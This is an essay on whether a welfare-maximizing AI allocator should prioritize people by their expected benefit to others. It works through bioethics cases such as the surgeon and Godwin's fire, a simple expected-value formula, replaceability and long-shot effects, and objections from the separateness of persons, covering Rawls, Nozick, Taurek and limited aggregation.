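# Should a welfare-maximizing AI give priority to people it expects to do more good?

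## What it means to rank people by their expected impact

Hospitals, charities and governments regularly have less to give than people need, so they have to choose whom to help. They commonly decide by need, the chance that treatment will work, waiting time or a lottery. Another basis is a person's instrumental impact, which is the good or harm to others that follows from helping that person. Bioethicists have argued for decades about whether instrumental impact should affect who gets an organ, a vaccine or a hospital bed. The question also arises for AI, because a system that aimed at the greatest total welfare would have a reason to give priority to people whose survival or success would benefit many others.

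The usual example is a surgeon. The bioethicists du Toit and Millum (2016), in *Are Indirect Benefits Relevant to Health Care Allocation Decisions?*, describe two patients, A and B, who have the same fatal illness. Only one dose of the cure is available in time. A and B are alike in every way that matters except that B is a surgeon who will save five other patients if she lives. Should she get the dose because of those five? William Godwin posed a version of this puzzle in 1793, set in a burning building. The philosopher Brock, in *Separate spheres and indirect benefits* (2003), supposes that the medicine could save either the surgeon or two ordinary patients. This version is harder because the lives the surgeon would save would have to outweigh the loss of an extra patient, whereas in du Toit and Millum's case they only break a tie.

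### Direct and indirect benefit

A direct benefit goes to the person who needs and receives the resource, in this case whoever gets the dose. An indirect benefit goes to third parties because the recipient got help. Saving the five lives is an indirect benefit. The five do not have B's disease. They need operations, and the dose helps them only by keeping B alive and fit to work. If she recovered but promptly left medicine, they would still die.

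In a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, B is a fast runner who could carry part of the drug to a third patient, C, who has the same disease. C's survival depends on B too, but du Toit and Millum count C as a direct beneficiary because C needs the drug and gets it.

Brock instead defines the direct benefit by purpose, as whatever the activity aims at. Du Toit and Millum object that people can describe the same purpose in several ways. The five lives are an indirect benefit if we describe the hospital's purpose in giving out the drug as curing this disease, but a direct one if we describe it as saving lives. Who needed the drug and who got it don't depend on the description, which is a good reason to define the terms by recipient.

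An indirect benefit need not be economic. The five lives are as much a health benefit as B's own. But as Brock points out, most indirect benefits of health care lie outside health, as when an employer gets a worker back. It is therefore easy to mistake unease about considering money in a medical decision for unease about indirectness.

### The maximizer's formula

Someone who cares only about total welfare can keep this distinction for bookkeeping but gives it no moral weight. For one good and several candidates, the maximizer's rule fits on a line:

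V(i) = b(i) + E[ΔW₋ᵢ]

Here i is a candidate for the good, and V(i) is the value of giving it to that candidate. The direct benefit, b(i), is how much better i's own life goes with the good than without it. ΔW₋ᵢ is the total change in everyone else's welfare if i gets the good. E denotes an expected value, so the maximizer weights each possible result by its probability. The maximizer gives the good to the candidate with the highest V.

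Both terms need a baseline, and the convenient one is the world in which nobody gets the dose. A dies both in that world and if B gets the dose, so A's death doesn't affect B's score. The maximizer takes A's death into account when it compares the two scores.

Count each life as one unit. In this simplified case, A's survival benefits only A, so V(A) = 1 + 0 = 1. The surgeon would survive and save five others, so V(B) = 1 + 5 = 6, an advantage of five lives. Now suppose the drug will certainly cure her but there is only a 60% chance that she will be back at work in time. The expected number of lives she saves is 0.6 × 5 = 3, so V(B) falls to 4 and her advantage to three. Real cases involve this uncertainty too. *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (Emanuel, Persad and colleagues, 2020) recommended putting health workers first but conceded that those sick enough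 to need a ventilator might not return to work.

The term for other people can be negative, since a person whose life the drug saves may go on to hurt someone. It also includes benefits of any size, however small. Du Toit and Millum discuss a choice between employed and unemployed patients with equal medical needs. Treating the employed patients would help the economy, but the benefit would be spread so thinly that perhaps no individual would notice it. A strict maximizer still adds up these tiny benefits, and if there are enough of them, their total determines who gets treated.

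### Replaceability

B's expected impact depends heavily on the baseline, which is what would happen if she died. Suppose a colleague would then do four of her five operations. Those four patients live either way, so B's survival adds only one life besides her own. V(B) is now 1 + 1 = 2, and her advantage over A has shrunk from five lives to one, even though she is as skilled as before and will do the same five operations. In Brock's version, with two ordinary patients on the other side, her advantage disappears because either choice saves two lives.

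A person is replaceable to the extent that someone else would do the same good if that person did not get help. The idea is familiar from career advice. 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on doing good with their careers, gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). Someone else would probably have taken the job if she hadn't, so her true impact is less than 100 lives.

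In 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)*, Gregory Lewis, a former UK doctor, estimated how much less good an additional doctor does than the average one. Dividing medicine's total contribution to health by the number of doctors gives about 70 lives saved per UK doctor over a career. But when a doctor leaves, the others drop their least important tasks to take over the leaver's most important ones. Lewis compared countries and found that the burden of disease falls steeply with the first doctors but hardly at all at British staffing levels. At those levels, he estimated that one more doctor saves about five years of healthy life per year of work, or roughly seven lives over 40 years. Adjusting for national wealth and other influences on health halves that figure. Crediting nurses and other staff for their share, and accounting for the applicant who would otherwise have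 taken the place at medical school, reduces it to one or two.

Not all of this applies to the surgeon on the ward. The correction for medical school doesn't apply, because B has already trained and nobody can train another surgeon in time. The figures are also averages over a whole career in a well-staffed country. In an epidemic, with half the staff ill, the same surgeon might be impossible to replace for a month and easy to replace afterward.

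80,000 Hours came to think that it had oversold the argument, and apologized for the effect on people's career choices. A vacant post may stay vacant, the next-best candidate may be much worse, and whoever fills the post leaves a gap elsewhere. B's colleague could leave such a gap too. If one of his own patients dies because he is covering her four operations, then saving B also saves that patient, and V(B) goes back up to 3.

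Studies of doctors who leave their practices show how much a doctor's impact depends on the setting. *Left by a Trusted Physician and Colleague* (Ellegård, Kjellsson and Monsees, 2025) followed 21,737 patients in southern Sweden whose main family doctor left, across 323 departures. The effect on the patients' use of health care was negligible, and what little changed came mostly from the practice being short-handed. Patients there belong to a group practice, often see several of its doctors, and stay registered when one leaves. In the United States, *The value of relationships in healthcare* (Sabety, 2023) found that patients who lost a longstanding primary care doctor had a 4% higher death rate and made 4% more emergency visits. The two results are not strictly comparable, since the Swedish study measured care use and not deaths, and neither concerns surgeons. Still, they make it hard to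 treat impact as a fixed trait of a person or a profession, so an allocator who knows only that B is a doctor does not yet know V(B).

### Worth, desert and usefulness

People who argue about such cases often treat three separate questions as one: whether some lives matter more in themselves, whether some people deserve more for what they have done, and whether helping some people does more good than helping others. Ranking people by V(i) addresses the last question, which is the only one at issue here.

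The maximizer can agree with nearly everyone else that no life matters more than another. In the arithmetic above, A, B and each of the five count for one. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, likewise argue that giving essential health workers priority for the sake of others does not treat them as "counting for more in themselves". It is disputed whether counting everyone equally in the sum is enough to respect them as equals.

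Desert depends on what a person has already done. Persad and colleagues discuss it as reciprocity, which Fenton, in *Reciprocity and Resources*, describes as "fair return for services rendered". A retired surgeon who saved thousands of people has a stronger case based on desert than a trainee who has yet to save anyone, but the trainee has the stronger case if priority depends on future good.

Actual policies mix desert and impact. Emanuel and colleagues gave one reason of each kind for letting sick health workers have ventilators first: priority would recognize the risks they had taken, and it might discourage absenteeism. The Seattle committee that rationed kidney dialysis in the 1960s considered both past performance and future capacity to help others. Members of the public can tell the two kinds of reason apart when asked. In *What are the views of Quebec and Ontario citizens*, a study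 of tiebreakers for critical care in a pandemic, some participants favored health workers because they could save more lives once they recovered, but giving them priority as thanks for past sacrifice got little support.

### Rescue, grants and everyday help

In the surgeon case, treatment saves a patient's life, so the direct benefit is very large, and a patient who isn't treated dies. Two patients of similar age and prognosis have about the same b(i), so any difference in their effect on others is likely to determine who gets priority.

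Opportunities such as research grants differ from lifesaving treatment. A foundation usually funds research for results that will benefit other people, so the expected benefit to others matters more than the applicant's own gain. Rejection isn't fatal, and the applicant can apply elsewhere. People can also be ranked for everyday help, such as whose call to answer first or whose problem an AI assistant spends more effort on. Each of these choices matters little, but there may be millions of them. Someone can consistently want grant panels to choose the applicants most likely to make discoveries and still deny that such people should get the last dose of a drug.

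### When an AI does the allocating

A welfare-maximizing AI is one that ranks its options by the expected total welfare of everyone affected. When it is choosing which person to help, V(i) is the score it gives the option of helping person i. The definition concerns how the system chooses, so it covers both a system that maximizes welfare in everything it does and one that does so only within a single job, such as ordering a waiting list.

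Brock argues that whether to count every effect depends on the level of the decision. Legislators who divide money between hospitals and highways may reasonably do so, since they are not choosing between one sick person and another. A doctor choosing between patients mostly should not, partly because frightened and seriously ill people need to trust that their doctor is on their side. An AI that allocates care for a whole health system would work at both levels, because it would apply one rule to a population and each output would name a person. Brock's guideline therefore gives reasons both for and against letting it count every effect.

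Brock notes that doctors have little training in estimating effects outside health, and they mostly do not try. An AI with access to people's records could estimate everyone's impact, accurately or not, and use the estimates in every decision. A doctor who chooses the surgeon over A does so once, and A may never face such a choice again. But if one system ranked people by impact for hospital beds, training places and grants, and if the qualities that make someone useful in one setting tend to make them useful in others, the same people would come last on every list.

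The calculation also depends on how many doses there are to give. A doctor with one dose can take the rest of the hospital as given, but an AI with thousands of doses cannot, because its own choices determine who is left to operate. Suppose two surgeons are ill and either could do the same five operations alone. With no one else to operate, each scores 6. Once one of them has had a dose, the other scores 1, the same as A. An AI that worked down a fixed list of scores would give the first two doses to the surgeons, and the second dose would save no more lives than if it had gone to A.

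## The case for counting every effect

An AI that recalculated everyone's score after each dose would avoid the mistake with the two surgeons. But recalculating doesn't settle whether usefulness to others should affect who gets a dose. People who think it should argue that the lives of the surgeon's five patients matter as much as hers or A's.

### Godwin's fire

In *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), the English philosopher William Godwin imagined a fire in the palace of François Fénelon, archbishop of Cambrai, whose book *Télémaque* was a thinly veiled attack on the French monarchy. Godwin held that a rescuer who could save only the archbishop or his chambermaid should save the archbishop. The essayist Charles Lamb later called this "the famous fire cause" (*William Godwin*, 2020).

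Godwin made the argument in a chapter called *Of Justice*. He defined justice as impartial treatment of everyone in matters that affect their happiness, and gave two grounds for saving Fénelon. One was that Fénelon had higher faculties and so was capable of "a more refined and genuine happiness". The other was that everybody belongs to a society, so the rescuer should save the life "most conducive to the general good". In his example, the fire breaks out just after Fénelon has conceived *Télémaque*. Saving him would benefit the thousands of readers whom the book would cure of some error or vice, and each of them would go on to improve others.

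Only the argument from the general good concerns instrumental impact. The argument from higher faculties is about the worth of the two lives in themselves, and a maximizer who counts every life equally can drop it. The timing of the fire also matters. Fénelon is irreplaceable because he has not yet written his book and nobody else can write it. If the fire had broken out after publication, readers would have had the book whether or not he was saved, and the case for saving him would have rested on gratitude for it or on whatever he might write next.

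Godwin allowed no exception for the rescuer's own family. In the first edition, the chambermaid might be the rescuer's wife or mother. By 1798 Godwin had replaced her with a valet, who might be the rescuer's brother, father or benefactor. Godwin asked what "magic" there was in "the pronoun 'my'" that it should overturn an impartial judgment. He added that the valet himself ought to choose to die so that Fénelon could live.

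Godwin anticipated several objections. One was that a son owes his father a special debt. Godwin answered that a benefactor deserves esteem for helping a human being, not for helping me in particular. Otherwise two people with different benefactors could each be right to rank their own above the other's. Another objection was that we know our friends' merits better than strangers'. Godwin agreed that this could excuse a wrong choice but denied that it could make the choice right. He conceded more to the argument that people should ordinarily provide for their own families first, since someone has to look after each person and this is one way to divide the work. But he thought this argument did not apply in more urgent cases.

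The clergyman Samuel Parr attacked Godwin from the pulpit in 1800. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000), Parr focused on Godwin's dismissal of family feeling and gratitude. Godwin replied in 1801 with *Thoughts Occasioned By The Perusal Of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon*. He stood by the fire case and regretted not using the stronger example of Brutus, the Roman who had his own sons executed.

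Yet Godwin had changed his mind about a good deal. In 1800 he listed three errors in his book, including "the unqualified condemnation of the private affections" and the belief that judgment, not feeling, moves people to act. In later editions he let affection guide people in ordinary life. Sydney Smith, reviewing the 1801 pamphlet in the *Edinburgh Review*, approved of his giving up the idea that general utility should be the immediate motive of our actions. Godwin had revised his account of what should move people, but he still thought that the rescuer should save Fénelon.

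Parr was defending a rescuer who can't leave his own mother to burn. His complaint has little force against a hospital or an AI, which has no relatives to save and which we expect to be impartial. But the chambermaid may still have a complaint of her own when a stranger passes her over for someone more useful.

Godwin's views also fit poorly with having an institution rank people. He held that each person must act on their own private judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that his principle therefore can't extend to politics, because it gives nobody authority over anyone else. He would have had reason to object to a state that ranked its citizens by usefulness, whether or not it used an AI.

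### Benefits that arrive through someone else

Brock gives the modern version of the argument, though he later qualifies it on grounds of fairness. Consequentialists hold that only consequences matter, and most other moral theorists accept that they matter to some extent. Indirect benefits are "no less real" than direct ones, so anyone who has a reason to bring about better consequences has a reason to consider all consequences. An allocator who leaves some out will sometimes choose a worse option because it looks better.

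His own version of the surgeon case shows how. An allocator who counts only direct benefits will save the two ordinary patients instead of the surgeon, because two lives count for more than one. The surgeon then dies, and so do the five people she would have operated on, which leaves two survivors out of eight. Giving her the drug would have left six, so the rule against counting indirect benefits leads to four more deaths.

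Brock observes that people routinely pursue goals indirectly, for instance by helping one group so that it can help another. Addiction treatment improves patients' health, but it also gets them back to work and eases the burden on their families. Advocates usually cite those further effects when they ask for funding. Similarly, when Germany set up the first universal health care system in the nineteenth century, one aim was to strengthen the state with a healthier workforce.

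Economic benefits seem the hardest effects to justify counting when deciding which patients to treat. Brock replies that the economic costs of illness use up resources that could have met other needs, including medical ones. If treating one group of patients saves enough money to treat a second group later, ignoring the savings leaves the second group's treatment out of the decision.

Some critics reply that a drug should serve the people who need it. The philosopher James Griffin asked why we should consider the drug alone, when doctors are medical resources too. Brock doubts that we should look at a choice about a single drug this way, and he thinks the fairness objection holds even if we should.

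Brock calls his argument a presumption, meaning that good reasons can defeat it. Many people would say, for example, that a sadist's pleasure in someone's suffering is no reason to let the suffering continue. That objection doesn't apply to the five patients' interest in staying alive, so anyone who wants to leave them out needs another reason, strong enough to justify a worse result.

### What a coin toss leaves out

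Many people would rather toss a coin than compare patients' usefulness. *Meaning, medicine, and merit* (Mogensen, 2019) tests this preference with a case in which Arkady and Baruq need the same treatment and would benefit equally from it. Treating Arkady would also help two other people, Cathy and Desmond, while treating Baruq would help nobody else.

Someone who tosses a coin chooses as they would if Cathy and Desmond didn't exist. Mogensen asks whether this treats Cathy and Desmond's well-being as having no moral importance. The question is uncomfortable for people who oppose priority by impact in the name of equality, because four people have a stake in the decision and the person tossing the coin considers only two of them. Cathy also has a complaint of her own, which doesn't depend on adding her benefit to Desmond's, so even a contractualist, who judges principles by the objections individuals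 could raise, might take it seriously.

Another worry is that giving priority to useful people would help those who are already doing well. Mogensen therefore supposes that Arkady starts with a well-being of 4, Baruq with 2, and Cathy and Desmond with 0. The treatment adds 2 for whoever gets it, and Arkady's recovery would also raise Cathy and Desmond to 1 each. The last two columns give the total well-being and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone is equally well off.

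| | Arkady | Baruq | Cathy | Desmond | Total | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat Arkady | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Treat Baruq | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.50 |

Treating Arkady widens the gap between him and Baruq, but the distribution as a whole becomes more equal by this measure.

This result depends on how inequality is measured. The gaps between all the pairs of people add up to 16 in both rows, and the Gini coefficient is lower in the first only because it measures those gaps relative to a larger total. The variance, which ignores the total, is slightly higher if Arkady gets the treatment (4.25 against 4). A more telling difference is that treating Arkady leaves the two worst-off people with something instead of nothing.

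The result also depends on where Cathy and Desmond start. If they started at 4, treating Baruq would leave all four people at 4, while treating Arkady would leave them at 6, 2, 5 and 5. So favoring the more useful patient can reduce inequality, but the case is no evidence that it usually does. Mogensen's real-world parallel is a policy that treats high earners first and spends the extra tax revenue on the worst-off. It would reduce inequality only if the government really spent the money that way.

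Perhaps the objection to giving top surgeons priority is that they have already been lucky. They had talents and opportunities that other people never got, and it seems unfair to reward them again with a hospital bed. Mogensen points out that a coin toss also lets luck decide. His opponent can answer that luck is acceptable when the reasons on both sides are equal. But whether they are equal is in dispute, since the benefit to Cathy and Desmond may be a reason to treat Arkady.

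Defenders of lotteries also say that a chance of treatment is a kind of share in it. Mogensen doubts this. If a coin toss decided whether he would get a fair trial and he lost, he wouldn't have received any part of a fair trial. The comparison isn't perfect, because a court can try everyone fairly, while a hospital with one dose can't treat everyone. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that someone who loses a lottery has received something that someone ranked too low to be treated hasn't.

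Mogensen does not conclude that public hospitals should rank patients by usefulness. He thinks the usual appeals to equality don't explain what is wrong with such a policy, and that the best objection concerns what it would express about people's standing.

### Following the effects forward

Brock's presumption sets no time limit on which benefits count. Beckstead's (2013) doctoral dissertation in philosophy, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, considers the effects of curing a child's blindness. The child has a better life, the parents have more time, the school spends less, and the child grows up to be a more productive worker. The people who benefit then benefit others. Many economies have grown exponentially since the Industrial Revolution, so extra resources early on may have compounded too. Beckstead suggests that if such "ripple effects" continue for long enough,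 they could be far larger than the benefit to the child.

He then reasoned that rich countries produce more innovation and have more productive workers, so saving a life there may have larger ripple effects. It now seemed more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country was "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal", a conclusion that later became notorious. In terms of V(i), the direct benefit is the same in both countries, but the expected benefit to everyone else is larger in the rich one. The same reasoning led him to give less priority to reducing the suffering of animals on factory farms, because he thought this work did little to shape the far future.

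The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2021 that this line of thought favors giving to the rich over the extremely poor, and that it reinforces racial subordination and white privilege. The worry has a plausible mechanism. People in rich countries are more productive partly because they have had better health care and schooling. If they are given more health care because they are productive, they will become more productive still, and the next ranking will favor them even more.

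Defenders of the passage stress the words "other things being equal". In practice they aren't equal, because saving a life costs vastly more in a rich country than in a poor one. If it costs a hundred times as much, a donor should prefer to save a life there only if that would do more than a hundred times as much good, ripple effects included. Inequality may also make societies less stable. If so, a policy that widens it would have harmful ripple effects, which a maximizer would have to subtract.

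Beckstead also set aside questions of justice and special obligation, and called his arguments highly speculative. He wrote that no one knew how much the ripple effects of ordinary good deeds shape the far future, or whether they improve it. This is a major obstacle to ranking actual patients, because the ranking depends on the size of those effects.

The point about cost is a good answer for a donor deciding how to spend money, but a weaker one for an allocator who already has the goods. Delivering a donated dose of vaccine may cost about as much in one country as in another. Other things are then nearly equal, so the condition that was supposed to make the passage harmless no longer protects people in poor countries. The appeal to instability still applies, but nobody has shown that the effect is large enough to reverse the ranking.

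Both replies also assume the maximizer's way of deciding. They are objections to the result of the calculation, so they would fail if better figures favored the rich. Someone who thinks the ranking would be unjust regardless of the figures needs a different argument.

### When small chances outweigh the patient

Once the possible benefits to others are large enough, the patient's own welfare may hardly affect the decision. Suppose that treatment would give a young biologist 40 more years of life. If she lives, there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that she will make a discovery worth a million years of life to other people, which could mean ten extra years each for 100,000 of them. The expected benefit to others is

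1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 life-years,

and V is 40 + 100 = 140. More than two-thirds of her score comes from something that will almost certainly never happen.

Suppose the maximizer must choose between the biologist and two other patients, who would each gain 40 years but have no such chance of a discovery. Together they score 80, so it treats the biologist. It would do so even if treatment gave her only one more year, as long as her chance of making the discovery stayed the same, because 1 + 100 is still more than 80. In 9,999 out of 10,000 such cases, two people would lose 40 years each and no discovery would follow.

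Much smaller chances can break a tie. A one-in-a-billion chance of the same discovery is worth a thousandth of a life-year, or about nine hours. If two patients were otherwise equal, a strict maximizer would save the one with those extra nine hours of expected benefit.

The maximizer can reply in several ways without changing its theory. First, the biologist may be replaceable. Beckstead notes that if Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done it later. If another laboratory would make the biologist's discovery five years after her, saving her only brings it forward by five years, and the benefit may be far less than a million life-years. Second, she might also do great harm. A 1 in 10,000 chance that her work causes the loss of a million life-years would exactly cancel the expected gain of 100 life-years. Third, if the allocator knows nothing that distinguishes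 one patient's prospects from another's, it has to assign everyone the same expected gain. Those gains cancel out in a choice between two patients, so the direct benefit decides.

These replies hold only if the facts support them. A degree or a job title may be slight evidence that one patient is more likely than another to make a discovery. If a million life-years are at stake, slight evidence is enough to favor that patient, though how far anyone could trust the resulting estimates is a separate question.

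The maximizer would have to give something up to rule out this result. It could ignore very small probabilities, but then it would no longer be maximizing expected welfare. It could give less weight to the future or to people who don't yet exist, but then welfare would count differently depending on when it occurs or whose it is. Such discounting also wouldn't help if the 100,000 beneficiaries were already alive.

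The maximizer might instead put an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. Total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome has the most total well-being, has no such limit, because each additional happy person adds the same amount. Even in a theory with a limit, the limit would have to be implausibly low to affect this case, since a million life-years is only about 12,500 lives of 80 years each. Changing theories may not help much with long-run effects either. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) argues that long-run effects are overridingly important on a wide range of moral and decision-theoretic views, not only total utilitarianism.

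Beckstead recognizes that if infinitely good outcomes are possible, the simplest assumptions behind his thesis imply what he calls fanaticism, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. He argues that rejecting fanaticism means rejecting other principles that seem very obvious, and he admits that he has no solution. He advises us to keep using our inconsistent principles, but "tastefully", which seems hard to write into a formula for V(i).

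He does offer the maximizer a more practical solution. A financial trader may earn more by following simple rules than by calculating the expected return on every trade. Similarly, following the rule "maximize predictable benefits to people alive today" might work better than trying to benefit future generations directly, even if the theory behind the rule is less sound. A maximizer could adopt such a rule without changing its theory, and the biologist's 1 in 10,000 chance would no longer affect the decision. But it would adopt the rule only because following it did more good overall. If long shots became easier to predict, the same theory would require the maximizer to count them again.

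## The objection from the separateness of persons

Even a maximizer that ignored long shots would add everyone's gains and losses together. When it gives the surgeon the dose, it chooses six lives over A's, and A gets nothing in return for dying. Many critics of utilitarianism think that adding gains and losses this way overlooks the separateness of persons, the idea that a gain to one person does not compensate someone else for a loss, although a later gain to the person who lost might.

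### One person's choice, extended to everyone

People often accept a loss now for a larger gain later, for instance by going to the dentist. In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher Rawls (1999) argued that the most natural way to arrive at utilitarianism is to apply the same reasoning to a whole society. Utilitarians imagine an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were his own. Once all the desires belong to one imagined person, dividing resources is like deciding which goods a business should produce, and the right answer is a matter of "efficient administration". Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Because a society consists of many people with separate aims, he saw no reason to expect a principle of choice for one person to suit it.

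His description fits an AI that ranks patients by V(i). The term for everyone else, E[ΔW₋ᵢ], is a single number, which can be the same whether helping i would save a few strangers' lives or make a million strangers very slightly better off. But Rawls also wrote that a moral theory which ignored consequences would be "irrational, crazy". He objects to how the maximizer combines people's gains and losses, which is no reason to leave out the surgeon's patients.

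In *The Justification of Equality*, a 1977 lecture, Nagel shared Rawls's concern but did not find his argument decisive, because someone can believe that more good is better than less without thinking of society as one big person. On Nagel's own account, we imagine ourselves in other people's positions one person at a time. This gives us a separate concern for each of them, so their claims do not all "go into a big hopper". To settle a conflict, we consider each outcome from each person's position and choose the outcome that is least unacceptable to the person who finds it hardest to accept.

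Nagel's example is a parent with two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability. The family can move to the city, where the disabled child could get special medical care, or to the suburbs, where the healthy child would benefit more than the disabled child would in the city. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, and thought it would be just as urgent if the family had another healthy child who would also gain from the suburbs. But he could not believe that the number of people who benefit never matters, and he accepted utility as a legitimate value alongside equality.

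Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, drew a stronger conclusion. He argued that "there are only individual people", and that a society is not a further being that makes sacrifices for its own later benefit. Using one person for the benefit of others therefore "uses him and benefits the others". He inferred that people have rights that limit what anyone may do to them, even when violating a right would prevent more violations of the same right.

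### Compensation, use and adding up

These passages contain at least three complaints, about compensation, use and adding up, and they have different consequences for the surgeon.

It is true that A dies and gets nothing back, which is the complaint about compensation, but if A gets the dose, the surgeon and her five patients die and get nothing back either. Someone bears an uncompensated loss whichever patient the doctor treats, so a ban on such losses would rule out every option. It would also rule out taxing the rich to help the poor. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, cite David Brink's observation that Rawls's own theory often requires uncompensated sacrifices from the wealthy. People also don't have to imagine society as a single being to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. According to an essay in *Reading Nozick* (1981), it is enough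 to believe, as most people do, that it is better for each of ten people to receive a benefit than for one person to receive it.

Nozick's complaint about use does not protect A either. If the hospital killed A and gave A's organs to the five, it would be using A to save them. In the surgeon case, A's death does not help save anyone, and the five would do just as well if A had never fallen ill. Nozick also described a conception of rights on which failing to provide people with things they badly need does not violate their rights. On that conception, whether A is wronged depends mainly on who owns the dose. Nobody may take it from A if A owns it, however many lives the surgeon would save, but if the hospital owns it, A has no right to it for the hospital to violate. The further charge that choosing the surgeon for her usefulness treats someone as a mere means belongs with the objection from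 equal moral status.

The complaint about adding up claims is more useful for judging instrumental impact. A claim is a reason to help someone that is owed to that person. The doctor may compare A's claim with the claim of each person on the other side, but may not add their claims together to outweigh A's. How strongly this counts against helping a useful patient first depends on how much each person on the other side stands to gain, not on their combined gain.

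### The surgeon's patients are separate people too

Each of the surgeon's five patients has only one life, just as A does. If respecting the separateness of persons means considering how a decision looks from each person's position, the surgeon has to consider the five patients' positions too.

Some contractualists have developed this point into an argument for counting indirect benefits in health care. They follow T. M. Scanlon, who holds that we should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The strength of a person's objection depends on the urgency of their interest, which is not the same as the strength of their desire. In an example of Scanlon's that Nagel quotes, someone would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. His claim to help with the monument is still weaker than his claim to help with getting enough to eat would be.

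The argument begins with a presumption like Brock's in favor of counting effects on third parties. Its defenders reject three reasons for ignoring these effects in health care: fairness, Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, and the equal worth of persons. They conclude that if the third parties' interests are more urgent than the competing health interests, health managers should sometimes choose the option with the worse direct effect on health.

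Suppose a clinic can relieve the same moderate back pain in either 100 retired people or 80 single parents, whose pain stops them from looking after their small children. Treating the retired people has the better direct result. But a small child's interest in being looked after is more urgent than anyone's interest in relief from moderate back pain, so the parents should come first.

This rule is narrower than the maximizer's, because a million small conveniences do not add up to an urgent interest. It is also harder to apply, since its defenders concede that urgency is vague and difficult to measure, and some comparisons will have no clear answer. But people who care about the separateness of persons can accept the rule, so separateness alone is no reason to exclude indirect benefits. Du Toit and Millum examined four arguments against counting such benefits and similarly concluded that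 none gives a good reason to ignore a benefit because it is indirect.

### The surgeon, the high earner and the researcher

In each of three cases, the last dose can save either one useful patient or two ordinary patients. The first useful patient is a surgeon who would save five other people. The second is a high earner whose taxes would make a million people better off by the equivalent of one hour of healthy life each, or about 114 years in total. That is nearly three lives if treatment gives each patient 40 more years. The third is a researcher with a 10% chance of finding a treatment that would save 100 children not yet born, which is an expected ten lives. If it includes each useful patient's own life, a maximizer would count saving the surgeon as 6 lives, the high earner as nearly 4 and the researcher as 11. It would count saving the two ordinary patients as 2, so it would let them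 die in all three cases.

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) denied that we have a duty to save the larger group just because it is larger. He imagined a drug that could save either one person, David, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each. If David owned the drug and we told him that five deaths would be worse than one, he could ask, "Worse for whom?" It would be worse for him if he died, and none of the five would suffer more than one death. Taurek thought that David could keep the drug, and that another owner could give it to David simply because they liked him.

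Taurek noted that people who would save the five usually allow for special circumstances, such as David being close to discovering a wonder drug or negotiating a lasting peace. These people already count instrumental impact. Taurek did not endorse this, and the two ordinary patients could ask the surgeon, the high earner or the researcher David's question.

But Taurek's argument depends on the drug having a private owner, who may have favorites. He accepted that an army doctor with five sick soldiers would have to treat them even if he preferred to save a foreign friend. A public hospital's drugs do not belong to its doctors or its software, so the hospital needs some way to decide between competing claims. Readers often take Taurek to require giving everyone an equal chance, though Lang and Lawlor (2016) argue in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism* that his position was weaker.

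Scanlon compares claims one at a time but lets numbers break ties. His reason, as Chappell explains in *Separate people have independent value* (2025), is that it would seem disrespectful to a second person if their life gave us no additional reason to act. If indirect claims count, the surgeon gets the dose under this rule. Her claim balances that of one ordinary patient, the claim of one of her own patients balances that of the other ordinary patient, and the four other lives she would save break the tie.

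On this view, the two ordinary patients take priority over the high earner. His claim balances one of theirs, which leaves the other patient's claim to 40 years of life to be weighed only against claims to an hour each. In Scanlon's own example, a man called Jones is in severe pain after an accident in a television station's transmitter room. Helping him means interrupting a football game, and it seems right to do so however many people are watching.

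Strict one-to-one comparison also has odd results. Chappell and Meissner describe a choice between giving one adult 50 more years of life and giving a million children with cancer five more years each. The adult has the most to gain, but it seems clearly better to help the children. Limited aggregation avoids this problem by letting claims add up only if they are close enough in strength to the strongest claim on the other side. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) defends a version in which a claim is stronger the more a person stands to gain and the worse off they would be without help. The allocator discards claims that are too weak and then satisfies the largest sum of the rest. Preventing enough cases of paraplegia can therefore take priority over saving a life, but preventing any number of headaches cannot.

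Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, offers a test for which claims are close enough in strength. He imagines a person who is as self-interested as morality allows and has to choose between meeting their own claim and meeting a stranger's stronger one. This person is allowed to use their own resources to avoid paraplegia even if a stranger then dies, but not to let a stranger die to avoid a headache. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. In it, 64% would let one person die to prevent enough cases of paraplegia but not to prevent headaches, however many. Another 31% would not let the person die in either case, and 4% would in both. He warns that the sample probably doesn't represent even philosophers.

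The surgeon's patients pass Voorhoeve's test easily, and so would the patients of a surgeon who restored people's ability to walk. The high earner's beneficiaries fail it, because each would gain only an hour, and nobody may let a stranger die for that. Their gains would not break a tie between the high earner and a single ordinary patient, so the doctor could toss a coin. An AI that stored only V(i) could not apply this rule, because a million separate hours and three lives of 38 years add up to about the same total. It would have to record how much each person stood to gain.

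The researcher is the hardest case, partly because nobody knows whom she would save. Suppose ten million children will be at risk of the disease. Saving her improves each child's chance of survival by one in a million. That is worth about 40 minutes of expected life, so each child's claim looks too weak to count. But if her research succeeds, 100 particular children will survive because of her, and each of them has a claim as strong as any patient's. So a supporter of limited aggregation has to decide whether to discount claims for improbability before comparing them. Voorhoeve doesn't settle this, because for simplicity he considers only outcomes that are certain.

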